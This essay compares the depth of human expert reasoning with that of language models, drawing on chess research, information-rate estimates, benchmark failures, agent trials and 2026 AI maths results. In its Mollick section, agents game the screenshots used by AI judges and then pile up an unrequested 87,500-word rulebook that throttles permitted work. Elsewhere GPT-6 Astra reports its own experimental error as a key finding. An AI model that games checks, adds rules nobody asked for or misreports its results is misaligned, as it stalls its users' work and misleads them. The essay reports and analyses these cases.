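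Chunks also affect how players choose a move. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found earlier that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and look about as far ahead. But masters consider good moves from the start, while weaker players spend much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. In Chase and Simon's account, practice turns slow, conscious deduction into fast, unconscious perception, though researchers still disagree about how much searching ahead contributes to a master's strength.

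A master's first impression of a position draws on a huge store of patterns and takes very little time, much like a model's forward pass. This similarity complicates the claim that people think deeply while models are shallow. A fair comparison would match a single forward pass with a person's snap judgment, and a long chain of written reasoning with an hour of deliberate thought.

Human expertise can also be narrow, so people's abilities are uneven too, even within chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialize in particular openings, the first moves of a game. These players were about one standard deviation better at remembering positions and solving problems from their own openings than from others. A grandmaster playing an unfamiliar opening would perform only at master level.

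### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how much information a person can process per second when doing a task. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Ten bits are enough to choose among about 1,000 possibilities (2^10 = 1,024). Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, that the typist could produce roughly that many different strings of letters in the next second.

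The rate is also low when people memorize information, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second. By comparison, the color-sensitive cells in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

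Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. The early stages of vision and hearing handle many signals at once, but a person at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and even a chess grandmaster examines possible moves one by one. This may be because brains first evolved to steer bodies. An animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has little use for considering many paths at once.

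The figure of 10 is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. It also gives about 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages, so the result probably depends on how predictable one assumes language to be. A lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second for selecting and prioritizing information, comes from *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016). All these rates are far below 1.6 billion.

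A more basic objection is that the measure leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. When a person turns one face of a Rubik's cube, it counts the choice of face but not the precise coordination of fingers, touch and vision. Similarly, a few words between colleagues can call up a large body of knowledge they already share. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behavior.

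The main problem with using the figure of 10 bits per second to judge depth is that it measures information, not steps of reasoning. A judge who thinks for an hour and then chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" has expressed only one bit. The figure is therefore evidence that conscious thought is narrow, but not evidence of how deep it is. By the same measure, a model is much faster than a person. If it writes 100 tokens a second, with about four characters per token and one bit per character, it produces about 400 bits per second.

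### Who takes more steps?

A rough sum gives a more direct comparison of depth. Suppose one step of human thought takes 10 milliseconds, roughly the time one group of neurons needs to respond to another. An hour of thought then contains

3,600 s / 0.01 s = 360,000 steps

A model with 80 layers that writes 20,000 tokens goes through

80 × 20,000 = 1,600,000 layer steps

By this count, the model takes more than four times as many steps as the person.

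But the brain has no central clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds, and nobody knows whether a layer does as much useful work as a round of neural activity. Larger units may be closer to what people mean by a step of thought. Chase and Simon estimate that a person needs about 2 seconds to recognize a chunk and store its label, and cite an estimate of about 0.3 seconds for retrieving each element of a chunk. If we match these with a written token and a sentence of 25 tokens, the comparison changes:

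| What counts as a step | Person, one hour | Model, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms of neural activity, or one layer | 360,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retrieving one element (0.3 s), or one token | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Recognizing one chunk (2 s), or one sentence | 1,800 | 800 |

The model is ahead in the first two rows and behind in the third, but the assumptions could easily be wrong by more than any of these margins. Many of the model's steps accomplish little, because later layers often just refine the choice of the next token, and many tokens are words like "the" that require no thought. People's minds wander too, so not all of their 360,000 steps serve the task.

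The amount of time and text compared is also arbitrary. An expert may spend a 40-hour week on a problem, or 14.4 million steps of 10 milliseconds. The model would need 180,000 tokens to match that number of steps, which would take half an hour at 100 tokens a second. The comparison favors the model even more for snap judgments. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, which is time for only about 10 steps, compared with 80 layers in one forward pass.

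Counting steps therefore gives no reason to call models shallower than human experts, as long as the models can write as they work. But the count ignores how much information each step passes to the next. The brain can feed a rich state back into itself without putting it into words, while a transformer's top layer can pass information to the bottom layer only through a token. If Chase and Simon are right about labels, though, conscious thought has a similar bottleneck, because a chunk's label, like a token, carries little information itself but lets the thinker recover much more.

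### Learning during the work

When an expert spends a month on a problem, an argument that took a page in the first week may become a single familiar idea by the fourth. The expert can then use that idea as one step in a longer argument, so learning lets them go further in the same number of steps.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns during a project exists only in the text it can currently read and in any notes it has saved. The amount of information that text can hold is not the main problem. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in at most 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. By the rule used for the typist, that is about 58,000 words of English, which would fit into an input of 128,000 tokens.

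Balesni and colleagues showed, in tests with invented facts, that a model can use information in its prompt more easily than information it has just learned through training.

Notes are less good at replacing the skill that comes from experience. They can record that an approach failed and why, but a sense of which approaches look promising is harder to write down, and that sense distinguished the masters in de Groot's research. A lawyer who has reviewed fifty contracts from the same supplier may notice that a clause is odd before being able to explain why. A model that relies on notes benefits only from the patterns it has put into words, and it has to reread and apply them each time.

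Developers could instead keep training a model on its own work, but narrow training can damage other abilities, as it did in some of the models that Curth and colleagues trained on family stories. A company would also have to store a separate version of the model for each customer's project and check that each was still safe and reliable.

Models improved greatly in 2026, but this problem was not solved. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, but they do so by keeping their findings in text. Developers also released new versions more often. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in the spring to GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Each new version can include lessons from the previous one, but what an agent learned about a client's project usually carries over only through its notes.

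Learning during work may therefore matter more than the number of steps, but mainly for projects that last weeks or months in a field with little published material. METR's tests, on which models' time horizons now reach about 27 hours, are too short to show how much worse a model does because it doesn't learn as a person would over a year.

### How alien is the profile?

Researchers can compare people and models directly on next-word prediction, because people also predict words as they read and slow down when a word surprises them. Until about 2022, language models that predicted text more accurately also matched people's reading times more closely. The relationship then reversed. Oh and Linzen explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the newer models predict so much better than people that the words they predict poorly are no longer the same ones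 that surprise readers.

Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory for the training data. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model can therefore predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers can't.

The other is short-term memory for the text itself. People sometimes accept a sentence like "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby word "table" interferes with "keys". Transformers make this mistake much less often. People also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models show only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that models may be able to consider several structures for the sentence at once, which would be a clear example of width.

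These differences shrink when researchers give models limits more like those of humans. Models match human reading times better when they are trained on less text, and in one study the match was best at about two billion tokens. Several studies also found a better match when models had less access to earlier words. This suggests that people and models may predict words in partly similar ways but with very different amounts of memory. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts rather than from controlled experiments that vary memory.

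In other judgments about language, models are close to people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews research in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. But showing an image before the sentence pulled the models' ratings toward the middle of the scale and had almost no such effect on people's. Lappin suggests that people filter out the image, while models keep it as part of the context.

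Some apparent differences between people and models come from unfair tests. In one study, GPT-2 and similar models did worse than chance at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". People generally did better, but they had received instructions that the models had not. When another researcher put two examples in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion did better than people on almost every type of sentence. These models were different from those in the first study, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

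Lappin also describes a comparison of stories that people and five models wrote about sequences of film images. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45, or 0.48 and 0.46 with more detailed instructions. The human stories were also much less predictable, and Lappin thinks the results may reflect people's deeper understanding. The small gap in coherence is weak evidence for that. The researchers also measured predictability with language models, which can probably predict text by other language models more easily.

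Neuroscientists have also used the internal states of language models to predict brain activity in people who are listening or reading, with considerable success in the regions that process language. This suggests that models and brains represent some of the same information, though they could arrive at it by different steps. The results reveal little about the parts of the brain that plan or solve problems.

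The most consistent difference in this research is how much information people discard. Lappin argues that people depend on filtering and suppressing information because their memory is limited. A person who can keep only a few things in mind has to decide early which ones matter, while a model can keep everything and has less need to select. Small working memory might therefore help make experts good at judging what is important, but experiments on reading and rating sentences can't show whether this holds for expert work.

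## Which failures persist in the strongest models?

Hong tested expertise more directly in November 2026 by giving six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, then grading the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

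An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each model's score was the share of the graders' requirements it met, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried something similar in February, and that AI failed all of Ho's tasks. Fable's rise from 65% in October to 82% in the later round suggests fast improvement, though the two rounds may not have used exactly the same tasks.

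A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. The chances multiply, as in the ten-step job, so a model with an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements meets all of them only about 2% of the time. A model could therefore fail every task without completely lacking any one ability.

However, the missed requirements follow a pattern. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgment or picking up a style from examples. They could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. This resembles the memo with thirty undeveloped risks and is the study's best support for the idea that models consider many things but follow few of them through. In November, two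 Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but that is evidently a lower bar than the staff standard, and the task seems closer to clearly defined work.

The gap between the two leading models is unlikely to come from a limit on how many steps a model can do in a single pass. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models could, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor. If that limit were the main obstacle to this kind of work, GPT-6.2 Astra should do well at it, but it trails Fable 5.2 by 17 points. The argument would be stronger if we knew how much Fable 5.2 can do without written reasoning.

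Other tests rank the two differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. When one leading model has a weakness that its rival lacks, the cause probably isn't a limit that all transformers share.

### Old ideas and first drafts

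On Epoch AI's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Each of these errors could have several causes, but the causes lead to different predictions:

- If a forward pass has too few sequential steps, a model should improve when it can write more before answering.
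- If its attention is spread over too many demands, it should do better when it gets one demand at a time.
- If it stops too early, it should do better when something makes it continue.
- If it has poor perception or poor taste, none of these changes should help much.

Hong's study describes the errors but doesn't test their causes. For each error, the table gives the explanation that seems to fit best and an experiment that could disprove it.

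| Error | Likeliest explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | An early stop, or failure to recognize a new idea | Ask for 50 ideas and have researchers rate them without knowing their order. If the later ones are better, the model normally stops too early. |
| Relying on first attempts | An early stop | Require three different attempts before the model may choose one. If the best of them is no better than the first, stopping early was not the problem. |
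| Missing the key findings | Too many demands on attention, or poor judgment | Give the model five findings instead of fifty. If it still picks the wrong one, the number was not the problem. |
| Preferring its own output | Poor judgment | Hide who wrote each version and rewrite both in the same style. If the preference disappears, the model was responding to style. |

It can be hard to tell whether a model stopped investigating too early or reached the wrong conclusion. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It seems to have stopped too early, because asking why the runs came back empty would have exposed the mistake. But it may also have asked that question and settled on the wrong answer.

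In the other example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. A staff designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one. More steps would not obviously have helped Fable, since its chart already contained more than it needed. The model seems to have judged poorly what to leave out, or to have failed to infer from the samples that the style was sparse.

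The models' preference for their own work matters most, because it could also explain why they rely on first attempts. A model that overrates its first draft has no reason to write a second. It would also gain little from being made to write more drafts if it then had to choose among them. Suppose the quality of its drafts follows a bell curve, and its own ratings have a correlation of ρ with their real quality. If it writes n drafts and keeps the one it rates highest, the expected gain over a single draft, in standard deviations of quality, is

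gain = ρ · e(n)

where e(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With a correlation of 0.1, ten drafts gain the model 0.15 standard deviations, and a hundred gain it only 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8, ten drafts are enough to gain 1.23. For a poor judge of its own work, then, better judgment is worth far more than additional attempts.

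We can't infer the value of ρ from Hong's finding. A model might rank its own drafts correctly and still overrate all of them compared with a person's drafts. In that case, more drafts would help, but the model would stop before writing them.

The habit of reusing ideas could also limit research that requires something new, such as inventing training methods, where recent models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human invention, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

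### Accurate and joyless

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It also screened 22 business ideas and developed one, a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. It relied on infrastructure that did not exist yet, and Mollick ended the trial before finding out whether Fable could build that infrastructure.

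The clearest failure came in a literary project. Mollick asked Fable to recreate, in a fun and engaging way, a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The course had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, had other agents criticize every word, and had fact-checkers compare its claims with the sources. Neither Mollick nor other advanced models found a major error.

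But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course website with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish bell-ringing game. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them on its own.

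The quick fixes count against explaining the failures by a lack of steps or knowledge. Fable evidently had access to enough of both to produce a better site, but nothing prompted it to look again. For the poems, it had read Auden's published criticism as part of the same project, so it may have stopped too early or lost track of that material among everything else it was handling.

The joyless website is harder to classify. Mollick wonders whether the problem was a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness of the AI. The prompt asked for fun, so an unclear request can't be the full explanation. Fable's fact-checkers could compare a claim with a source, but there was no similar check for joy. Researchers could show a fresh copy of the model the original request and the finished website, and ask whether the website satisfied the request. If it answered no, the first copy had enough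 taste but failed to apply it, while a yes would make poor taste the better explanation.

This is one user's account. Mollick did not repeat the trials or give a person the same assignments, and he wrote the prompts to see what the model could do, not to isolate the cause of a failure. The trials show that one of the strongest models available can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

### 204 sections of rules

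Mollick's largest project failed in almost the opposite way, because the agents could not stop revising. A Chinese article about the trials, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes how Fable directed teams of agents that built 328 three-dimensional scenes in two days, entirely from code. The quality varied, and the teams repeated each other's ideas. Three independently built a cyclone of circling animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks.

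Mollick then told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had. They set up a test in which a revised world had to beat the old version in a blind vote by AI judges, based on 12 fixed screenshots. Teams soon began improving only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned the practice and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning the agents had an 84-section rulebook that nobody had requested. They added a rule for each new problem and never deleted an old one. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words.

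By then, each new world needed approval for its idea, a review by three AI judges, and a check of its code against the entire rulebook. Together, these steps took about a day. The number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to around ten. Mollick had Fable set up a separate team to examine the process, like management consultants. Their report was too long and dense for Mollick to read closely, but output rose to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place.

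This failure can't be explained by too few sequential steps or, at least for the project as a whole, by stopping early. By Claude's own estimate, the project involved about 25,000 agent tasks, and the agents carried their rules forward from day to day. The rulebook came to about 117,000 tokens (at four tokens for every three words), so the agents may well have had trouble applying all of it at once. But that trouble would be a result of the failure, because they had already added far too many rules by the time the rulebook was long enough to cause it.

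The agents seem to have checked each part of the work without checking whether the whole still served its purpose. Fable did the same with its paper on entrepreneurship. Whenever a critic raised an objection, Fable added another analysis and removed nothing, until the paper was 182 pages long. The critics and judges looked for faults to repair, and none objected that the work was too long or repetitive. Mollick thinks a large part of being an expert is knowing when one's work is not yet good enough.

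This is consistent with Lappin's observation that people filter out information while models keep it. It could also support a version of the wide-but-shallow hypothesis, because the agents handled hundreds of separate problems but never pursued the question of what the rules were for. But the evidence doesn't show whether the agents lacked judgment or had bad instructions. Mollick concedes that the vague order to polish started the trouble, and the agents were rewarding each other for winning votes. Human organizations also build bureaucracies this way, so the failure is not unique to models.

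Epoch AI's models settled for their first attempts, while Mollick's agents revised for days. A system that can't tell how good its work is could stop too soon or too late, depending on its instructions.

### Reading a clock

The best-known failure at a simple task is reading a clock with hands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses it to illustrate jagged intelligence and reports that the best model was 50.1% accurate on the ClockBench test. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High but reports a score of 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people.

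Alek Safar made ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, from scratch so that models could not have seen its pictures in training. It contains 180 clocks in 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and various orientations, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. In the first tests, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%.

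A gap of 40 points therefore remained in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The best score had already risen from 13% to 50% since the first tests, so the gap could have narrowed a great deal by December. Clock reading is a recent failure, but there is no good evidence that the strongest models still misread clocks.

It is still useful for testing explanations, because the chain of reasoning is so short. IPTC (2026), a research center at the Technical University of Madrid, describes the steps as finding the hands, judging their direction and translating that into a time. The hands do have to be read together. With h for the hour and m for the minutes, the hour hand's angle from 12, in degrees, is

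angle = 30h + m/2

At 3:56 the hour hand is at 118 degrees, 2 degrees short of the 4. A reader who took the nearest numeral would answer 4:56, and would have to use the minute hand to correct the hour. This adds a step, but GPT-6 Astra can complete much longer chains of steps without writing them out.

More written reasoning did not reliably help either. On an older leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4% in the version that reasons before answering and 39.4% in the version that answers directly. GPT-5 scored 11.1% when set to reason at length and 32.8% in the version tuned for chat. The models in each pair may differ in training as well as in how much they write, and GPT-5.4 High, which later took the lead, also reasons at length. Still, the results make it unlikely that models misread clocks only because they take too few steps.

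*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* suggests that perception is part of the cause. The models read a dial almost perfectly when the pointer's tip reached the labels, but their accuracy collapsed when the tip stopped short and they had to extend its line outward. This is why they did worse with the short hour hand than with the long minute hand. The same weakness would affect reading speedometers and pressure gauges. People also have to extend the line, but they seem to do so at a glance.

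This failure has the best evidence here for a particular kind of cause, because the experiment varied the picture and kept the question the same. Dividing attention among too many demands is unlikely to explain it, since there is only one clock and one question.

### Failures that disappeared within months

Several weaknesses that looked basic in the first half of 2026 no longer count as persistent failures. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

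This narrows the gap between models and experts in learning on the job. If the models' weights stayed fixed between games, as they normally do, then text alone preserved most of what a person would have learned. But ten games provide far less experience than a year in a profession, and a board game gives clearer feedback than most clients do.

Models have made similar progress in other games. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty, up from barely beating it half a year earlier. In Epoch AI's work, Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test and partly automated it.

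Success is fairly easy to judge in each of these cases, but models are also improving at work that is harder to score because it depends on taste, judgment and a client's opinion. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. At its launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, which means the evaluators still preferred the professional's work on more than five projects out of six.

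## Do AI discoveries refute the claim that models are shallow?

Language models still do worse than professionals on most freelance projects, but in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. The mathematical results are most relevant to Lunt's argument that language models are basically incapable of the thinking that produces new insights. This version of the wide-but-shallow hypothesis is bolder than those about how many steps a model takes or how thorough its work is, because it puts a limit on what models can discover.

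### Finding insights and using them

Chess has at least 10^120 possible games, so nobody can examine them all. People can still play well because they learn to recognize bad moves, which lets them ignore nearly all of those games. Lunt calls a shortcut like this a "critical insight". For Lunt, deep thinking is the laborious search that discovers new insights, and shallow thinking applies insights that someone has already found. A model could write thousands of correct steps and still be shallow in this sense if every step used a familiar idea.

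Lunt's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself over three days, without studying any human games. The deep thinking happened during this training. Afterward, the program could beat people by applying what it had found. Lunt estimates that playing one game takes 10 to 100 billion times less computation than the training did.

Lunt thinks a language model works only like the finished Go player. Its early layers detect simple features and its later ones complex features, which works well for recognizing known patterns. But it has no loop in which it could try out strategies, notice what works and build on that. Lunt's *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* sums up the fault as "They're Too Wide". Lunt grants that recurrence would help, but only as an improvement to a flawed process. Lunt thinks real deep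 thinking would take a system that keeps learning while it works and, as a very rough guess, at least a million times the computing power of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025. If computing power grew 2.25-fold each year, reaching that level would take about 17 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that a model can use its chain of thought to make progress it can't make in a single pass, and that this would probably be enough with sufficient training. Lunt answered that any architecture would work if it were large enough, but that models had made basically no progress at deep thinking so far. Lunt wrote that models become about as smart as a shrimp once they leave the patterns they have learned. Both accept that written reasoning could in principle lead to discoveries, but they disagree about how much search that would take and whether anyone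 could afford it.

Ordinary problems can't easily settle whether models are shallow, because a model that solves a hard problem may have used an insight that a person had already published, perhaps 20 years ago on the Turkish internet, as Lunt puts it. A skeptic who took this suspicion far enough could dismiss any success.

### A tournament of new games

Lunt therefore proposed testing models on games that nobody has played. In the first version, a computer would generate the games at random. Each position would be a string of n zeros and ones, the players would take turns choosing between two moves, and a short set of rules would determine the next position. The model would have to say whether the first player can force a win within T moves.

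Knowing chess or Go would not help with such a game. But complexity theorists believe that no efficient method can decide every game of this kind, so people would also fail at many of them. Lunt thought a language model would so obviously fail that the test was not worth running, and later concluded that random rules would almost always produce an unplayable game.

A commenter suggested using hand-made board games instead, and Lunt ran a similar experiment, described in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025). Lunt designed three games that resembled chess, Go and Connect 4 but required different strategies. The players were four OpenAI models (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5), a program that moved at random, and five people who together counted as one player. Each person tried each game at most once. Each pair of players met once at each of the six games, for a total of 90 matches.

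| Game | GPT-5, points out of 5 | People, points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | 5 |
| Fantastical Chess (new) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go on a small board | 4 | 5 |
| Shove (new) | 5 | 4 |
| Connect 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 5 | 1 |

As Lunt had predicted, people did better, relative to the models, at complex games than at simple ones. At the two kinds of chess, people scored 9.5 points out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 8, but at the two simplest games people scored 5 and GPT-5 scored 10. Lunt also saw people work out new strategies during a match, while the models kept to obvious ones and missed wins that were one move away.

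Lunt also wrongly predicted that models would do worse at the new games, since they couldn't have memorized any insights about them. GPT-5 scored 14 points out of 15 at the new games and 13 at the classic ones, while people scored 9.5 and 14. GPT-5 may have won some of the new games just by looking a few moves ahead, which Lunt counts as shallow. Still, these results don't fit the idea that models depend on insights memorized from people.

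The human lead at complex games is only 1.5 points, and people played GPT-5 once at each game. Lunt, who calls this a pilot experiment, thought people would have a much larger advantage if everyone played each game 100 times, because models couldn't learn from practice. The best models can now learn from practice, at least in the board game Earthborne Rangers.

### A new code for an old conjecture

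Real research problems are a harder test. One of the most important that AI solved in 2026 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a network of points, each of which must get one of k colors. Every link between two points has a rule, and for any color at one end, exactly one color at the other end satisfies it. If u and v are the two ends, the rule is

color(v) = π(color(u))

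where π is a rearrangement of the k colors that can differ from link to link.

If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Once you choose a color for one point, the rules determine the colors of all the points connected to it, so you need to try at most k starting colors. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard when even a tiny share of the rules can't be satisfied. More precisely, the conjecture is that for any small ε, if there are enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some coloring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no coloring satisfies more than a share ε (99% and 1%, if ε is 1%). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has an efficient method. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems it is also NP-hard to get an answer even slightly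 better than a standard approximation method gives (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

OpenAI released an AI-written proof on October 6, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Proofs in this area usually encode each color as a much longer string of bits, designed so that a test can detect bad strings by reading only a few bits. Specialists had tried several of these codes, such as the "long code" and the "short code".

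Aaronson published text messages about the proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A noise test checks whether a string still gives the same answer after small random changes to the position where it is read. The construction is recursive and is neither the long code nor the short code. Moshkovitz also called the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and she asked GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims from different parts of it.

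These were first impressions from the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. Moshkovitz still thought there might be another proof that uses a more natural code. But a specialist would know which codes already exist, so her messages are good evidence that the code in this proof was new to the field.

People working on a related problem also needed a new code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard on September 11 that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later, Minzer and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer had worked on such questions for seven years, and the proof used a new error-correcting code. The rumors about OpenAI came before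 this preprint, so the AI probably did not take its idea from it.

Lunt defines a problem as requiring deep thinking if it isn't simple, the solver hasn't memorized the solution, and the solver's existing insights don't narrow the search enough. Few real problems will meet these conditions as clearly as this one.

### Hundreds of results, few of them counterexamples

The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an unreleased model produced them, almost all with a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing,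 which they estimate very roughly as 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

These figures are relevant to the dispute between Lunt and Kokotajlo about cost. The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 on average. Lunt had expected deep thinking to require an amount of computing power closer to that needed to train a model than to run one.

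The chains of reasoning may also have been very long. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about a million tokens in three hours. If it has 80 layers, it goes through 80 million of them in sequence. Using the rough comparison of one layer with 10 milliseconds of neural activity, that is about five and a half 40-hour weeks of human thought. (At the upper end of the estimate, 20 million tokens, some of the work must have run in parallel, unless the model writes much faster.)

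Part of the compute-intensive search may have happened during training. Practicing on many math problems could have taught the model general methods of proof, much as playing against itself taught AlphaGo Zero good strategy. But this would not by itself supply a new code for a particular conjecture.

The October release was one of many successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On November 20 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, joined the list of resolved problems. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a more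 general version of it, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. The share matters because a single exception disproves a claim about all objects of some kind, and a machine could find one by trying a huge number of candidates without understanding why any of them works.

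The results differ in how original they are. One 199-page paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, avoids a step where earlier attempts had stalled. It also relies on two other new results from the same release, so at least some of the AI's discoveries serve as steps in longer arguments.

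An insight in Lunt's sense should also make other problems easier. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians who come to understand the "clever new ideas" in the papers will find many new uses for them.

### Inventing a training method

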